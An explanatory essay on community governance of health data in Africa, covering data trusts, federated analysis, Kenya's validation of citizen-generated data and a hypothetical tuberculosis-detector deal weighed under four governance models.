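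A health data cooperative would pool patients' records under rules its members set, much as many people in South Africa save money together in clubs called stokvels. Unlike money paid into a stokvel, a record deposited with the cooperative also stays with the clinic, so a company that the cooperative turned away could still ask the clinic for it. The cooperative would have real bargaining power only if the clinic agreed to follow its decisions, or if the cooperative held information the clinic lacked, such as members' symptom diaries.

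A data trust separates the people who make decisions from the people who benefit. A charter states the trust's purpose, names the beneficiaries and sets out how people can withdraw. Trustees decide on requests to use the data, and in the strongest version they have a legal duty to put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of their own. Beneficiaries may have fewer votes than members of a cooperative, but they can take trustees to court for breaking their duty. The trustees can sue a data user who breaks the terms.

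Putting data in a trust is awkward because trust law normally deals with property. The South African dispute over whether anyone can own a data file would matter here. Choksi and colleagues add that European data protection law does not currently let people give a trustee their rights to move or erase their data. Some proposals therefore use contracts or charity law to copy the structure of a trust without relying on trust law.

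Michigan's newborn blood collection is one of the few published examples of a working trust of this kind. The state's health department has a duty to use the blood spots for public health, and scientific, ethical and community boards advise it. In South Africa, according to research that Choksi and colleagues cite, communities often rely on customary procedures because the official data protection bodies lack resources. A trust there could strengthen people who already have power, because ordinary members would struggle to get a regulator's help against them.

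### Analysis in place

A hospital can also let outsiders use its records without giving them a copy. The Nairobi clinics answered researchers' questions with totals. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model by sending only changes to the model. Panji and colleagues describe eLwazi, an African platform under development that helps researchers find datasets held in different places and run analyses on a chosen computer system. The host and the researcher agree on terms, and if the researcher breaks them, the host can cut the connection the same day.

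*Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025) shows why several hospitals might want to work together. The company Sherpa.ai used a public collection of children's chest X-rays to simulate hospitals with different mixes of patients. Given one child with pneumonia and one without, the jointly trained model gave the sick child the higher score about 97% of the time, compared with about 64% for models trained on a single hospital's images. Sherpa.ai was testing its own software, and because the hospitals were simulated, the result does not show how well the method would work with power cuts or broken machines.

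*Surviving the Edge* (2026) identifies unreliable networks and too few available machines as major obstacles in Africa. *Equitable Federated Learning with NCA* (Lemke, Konstantin and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model that outlines structures in medical images. The model can train on ordinary smartphones and sends little data over the network, which could lower the cost of taking part.

### Data that Kenyans collect themselves

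Communities can also produce their own data, which lets them decide what questions to ask as well as who can use the answers. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics calls this citizen-generated data. Civil society groups collect most of it to monitor services or press for change. In 2022 the bureau adopted criteria for deciding which of this data to include in official reports on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

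Wambugu (2023), in *Use of Citizen Generated Data to Fill SDG Data Gaps*, explains how the bureau applies the criteria. The bureau first checks that the country needs a dataset and that the dataset is clear and credible. If it passes, the bureau scores its relevance, timeliness, accessibility, method and accuracy from 0 to 3 and averages the scores. Wambugu, who works at the bureau, reports that it struggled to decide how much weight to give each quality and where to set the minimum score. The criteria also cannot be used to score qualitative data, such as interviews about why women avoid a clinic.

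Few groups' data have met the guidelines of the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (KNBS). According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, which helped develop the guidelines, two of the first eight datasets qualified, both on children's learning. KNBS's director general, Obudho, reports in *KNBS Data Journey to an Evidence-Based Voluntary National Review* that by 2024 the bureau had examined data from about 30 civil society organisations and accepted data from two. The accepted data filled gaps in two of the 168 indicators that Kenya was tracking.

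The health data that passed validation by the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (KNBS) does not fit the label "citizen-generated" well. It came from Performance Monitoring for Action, a survey project that covers nine countries in Africa and Asia. The International Centre for Reproductive Health – Kenya runs the project in Kenya with the health ministry, universities and KNBS itself, according to the bureau's *Validation of Performance Monitoring for Action (PMA) Kenya Data* (2023). All 13 of the project's Kenyan datasets met the standard. This suggests that professional surveys can meet it, but offers little evidence that village groups can.

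Civil society has a say in how the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (KNBS) applies the rules. The bureau chairs a working committee that meets every three months. The Star's *KNBS unveils working committee on citizen generated data* (2023) lists Kenyan groups such as GROOTS Kenya and the Open Institute among its members. UN Women and the World Bank also have seats.

The Open Institute, a Kenyan organisation, makes a free data collection app called Sabasi. It runs on any Android phone and works without an internet connection (Open Institute, *Sabasi*, 2022). In 2020 the health charity Amref used it for COVID-19 contact tracing in eight African countries. Community health workers entered household data on their phones, and the app sent it to a central database. The app can serve a village survey or an international charity, and whoever runs the database controls the results.

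In October 2023, 70 young people from all 30 wards of Nandi County used the Sabasi app to map health facilities and schools. In three days they recorded about 240 of the county's 265 health facilities, including their locations, staff and condition, according to Open Institute's *Connecting the dots on Health and Education in Nandi County* (2023). County health staff checked the entries as they arrived. Residents gathered the data, but the county's planning department recruited them, and the results were to go on the county's data desk. Young people in Nandi have since used the app to score local services.

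With scorecards, residents rate their clinic and then plan improvements with its staff. The Council of Governors (2025), which represents Kenya's counties, credits them with cleaner clinics in Makueni and fewer deaths in pregnancy and childbirth in Nakuru, though those improvements could have other causes. The council also reports that some health workers resisted the feedback and that people feared victimisation. A woman who gives a low score to the only maternity ward nearby may have to give birth there soon afterwards.

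Relations with county governments also affect whether anyone uses the data. Open Institute's *When Data Belongs to the People* (2026) reports that civil society groups in Kilifi got good results when they helped residents understand official health data. Groups that published contradictory figures without consulting the county caused friction and missed opportunities. One county's refusal to share its data led the media to publish wrong numbers. Involving officials early can prevent such disputes, but a group that depends on their goodwill may hesitate to publish evidence of a failing hospital.

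The Open Institute also describes malaria work in Homa Bay County, where programmes concentrated on areas near water and missed highland areas with many cases. The analysis that found the mistake used the county's own official statistics. In that case, people needed access to government data more than a separate system of their own.

### A tuberculosis detector under four models

Suppose a foreign company wants to train a tuberculosis detector on 60,000 X-rays: 30,000 from a mining district, 20,000 from a farming district and 10,000 from a border town. The company offers the hospitals free use of the tool for two years. Many miners fear that employers will use it to turn away people with damaged lungs. National law allows the sharing and leaves the terms to the local body.

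| Model | Decision | Terms | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access committee | Doctors, lawyers and patients vote on the company's request | Copy for tuberculosis research only; yearly reports | End the agreement, demand deletion, refuse new requests |
| Community licence | The districts agree on standard terms; any user who accepts them gets a copy | Credit; no use in hiring or insurance; free tool for public clinics | Sue the company, if somebody discovers the breach |
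| Data trust | Seven trustees vote | Ten years' free use; a fee that pays for nurses; a veto on sales to mining companies | Trustees sue the company; residents can sue the trustees |
| Analysis in place | Each hospital decides whether to connect | Training on hospital computers; each district keeps a copy of the model | Disconnect the company and sue under the agreement |

The access committee would examine the company's plan and ask whether the patients' consent covered a commercial product. If the committee copied H3Africa's rules, it might limit the company's use of the images but not its sale of the finished detector, which the company could describe as knowledge gained from the images. To limit that sale, the agreement would have to mention the trained model explicitly.

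The licence would be the quickest option for the company, because the districts would have negotiated its terms before the company arrived. It would also be the hardest to adapt. If another company later used the images to estimate how long a miner could keep working, the districts' ban on use "in hiring" might not clearly cover decisions about dismissal.

The trustees could bargain over details like these. But if each of the three districts chose two trustees, and those six chose a seventh as chair, the mining district's trustees could lose a vote on the deal by five to two, even though their district supplied half of the images and faced most of the risk. A charter could prevent this by letting any district withhold its own images.

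Analysis in place would give each district that choice automatically, since each hospital could disconnect its own computer. If the mining district disconnected, the company would lose half of its training images, perhaps including all the images of miners' lungs. It would then have good reason to return with a promise about employers. The result would still depend on who controlled the hospital's decision. The strongest arrangement would probably combine the last two models. Trustees, or a committee with real patient seats, would set the terms, and the images would stay in the hospitals.

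### Who speaks, and for whom

In the mining district, the community could mean the residents, the tuberculosis patients or the miners, and many miners may have homes elsewhere. An elected council would represent residents but might leave out migrant workers, whose X-rays the company most wants. A patients' association would know the disease better but might include few miners. Milne and colleagues similarly write that the same person may take part as a patient, citizen, consumer or campaigner, and that her role can affect the result.

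Supporters can reply that these problems are a reason to include several kinds of members rather than leave the decision to a ministry or company. A panel could reserve seats for patients and miners, choose some residents by lot, and require at least one patient to be present for every vote. The panel would still not be perfectly representative, but it would be harder for a few officials to decide alone.

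Local elites could still take over. A chief might support the company in return for a new community hall, and patients might keep quiet because they need his help with a land dispute. Recognised bodies can have the same problem, as some members felt that the San Council did not represent them. Fixed terms, published decisions, a ban on gifts and a right for each patient to withhold her own images would help. Supporters of community control can fairly reply that national officials may sell access too, and that residents can more easily question a chief they meet every week than an official in the capital.

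### Cost and speed

Panels cost money to run, even if members volunteer. Suppose a county panel has 12 members, meets six times a year and pays each person $50 a meeting for travel and lost earnings. That comes to $3,600 a year, and a part-time coordinator and legal advice might add $20,000. Panels in all 47 Kenyan counties would then cost about $1.1 million a year. This is about 3% of the $35 million a year, on average, that the American health framework set aside for Kenya's data systems, but it is far more than most village groups or patient associations could raise.

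Most working models rely on the external funders whose influence they are meant to balance. American funders have paid for both H3Africa and SickleInAfrica. A panel could charge companies for access instead, but that would give it a financial incentive to approve requests. A fixed levy on all health data projects, paid whether or not the panel approved them, would avoid that incentive. Neighbouring districts could also share one panel for routine requests and meet separately only when a project affected one of them more than the others.

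Delay is more dangerous in an epidemic. H3Africa's committee takes four to six weeks to review a complete request. If cases double every three weeks, they quadruple during a six-week review. A panel that meets every two months would be even slower.

Supporters of community approval can answer that communities can make most emergency decisions in advance. For example, a community could agree that health workers may share outbreak data immediately, but only to control that outbreak, and that any other use needs approval within 90 days. This works only if somebody writes the rules early and researchers know about them. Nobody seems to have measured how much community approval delays the response to African epidemics, or whether prior agreements reduce the delay.

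### Comparable figures

If every district chose its own questions, the country could not add up the answers. One district might count everyone who reported a fever as a malaria case, while another counted only people with a positive blood test. The first would seem to have far more malaria even if the true rates were the same. A district that refused to report would leave a gap in the national total, and the ministry might send too few drugs.

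The bureau's validation criteria are one answer to this problem. *Strengthening Trust in Official Statistics through Quality Assurance and Citizen-Generated Data* (2026), a conference paper on the bureau's methods, reports that the criteria have made citizen data more consistent and better documented. But only two of about 30 organisations passed, so the criteria have done more to keep weak data out of official statistics than to bring community data in. The bureau plans to train civil society groups, which could raise that number.

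Not all community data needs to be comparable. A scorecard showing that a clinic closes every Friday afternoon can help residents get it to open then, even if nobody can compare the clinic with one in another county. Supporters of community control could accept national definitions for a short list of indicators and leave the rest to local choice. They could also exempt routine totals from local vetoes.

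According to the Open Institute, the Statistics Bill under debate in Kenya would create statistics offices in the counties. These could change who makes some decisions about data and bring official data closer to residents, although they would still answer to a government.

### After the data or model has left

Every form of community governance is weakest once a copy of the data is abroad. A committee can demand that a company delete 60,000 X-rays, but it cannot search the company's servers, and the company would still have the detector it trained on them. Even when the data are analysed where they are stored, the company usually takes the finished AI model away and could sell it to the mining firms that the districts wanted to exclude.

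A ban on future access has little effect on a company that needs the data only once. A district trust could win in its own court and still have to persuade a court in the company's country to enforce the judgment. That could cost far more than the trust's annual budget. Unlike Worldcoin, a company that only buys data may have nothing in Kenya for the authorities to shut down.

Supporters of community governance reply that a good agreement gives the company reasons to comply before anyone goes to court. The districts could keep 3,000 X-rays for testing and let the company use them to check each new version of its detector only while it obeyed the terms. They could also ask for a deposit, which an independent bank would return after five years without a breach. The company could agree in advance to arbitration, a private process whose rulings courts in most countries will enforce. It could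 also agree to retrain or withdraw any model it built in breach of the terms.

These safeguards depend on the company wanting something more from the districts. If it already has a similar set of X-rays from elsewhere, it can refuse the terms. The three districts would have more bargaining power if other districts asked for the same conditions, or if the health ministry refused to buy any detector whose maker had broken an agreement with a Kenyan community.
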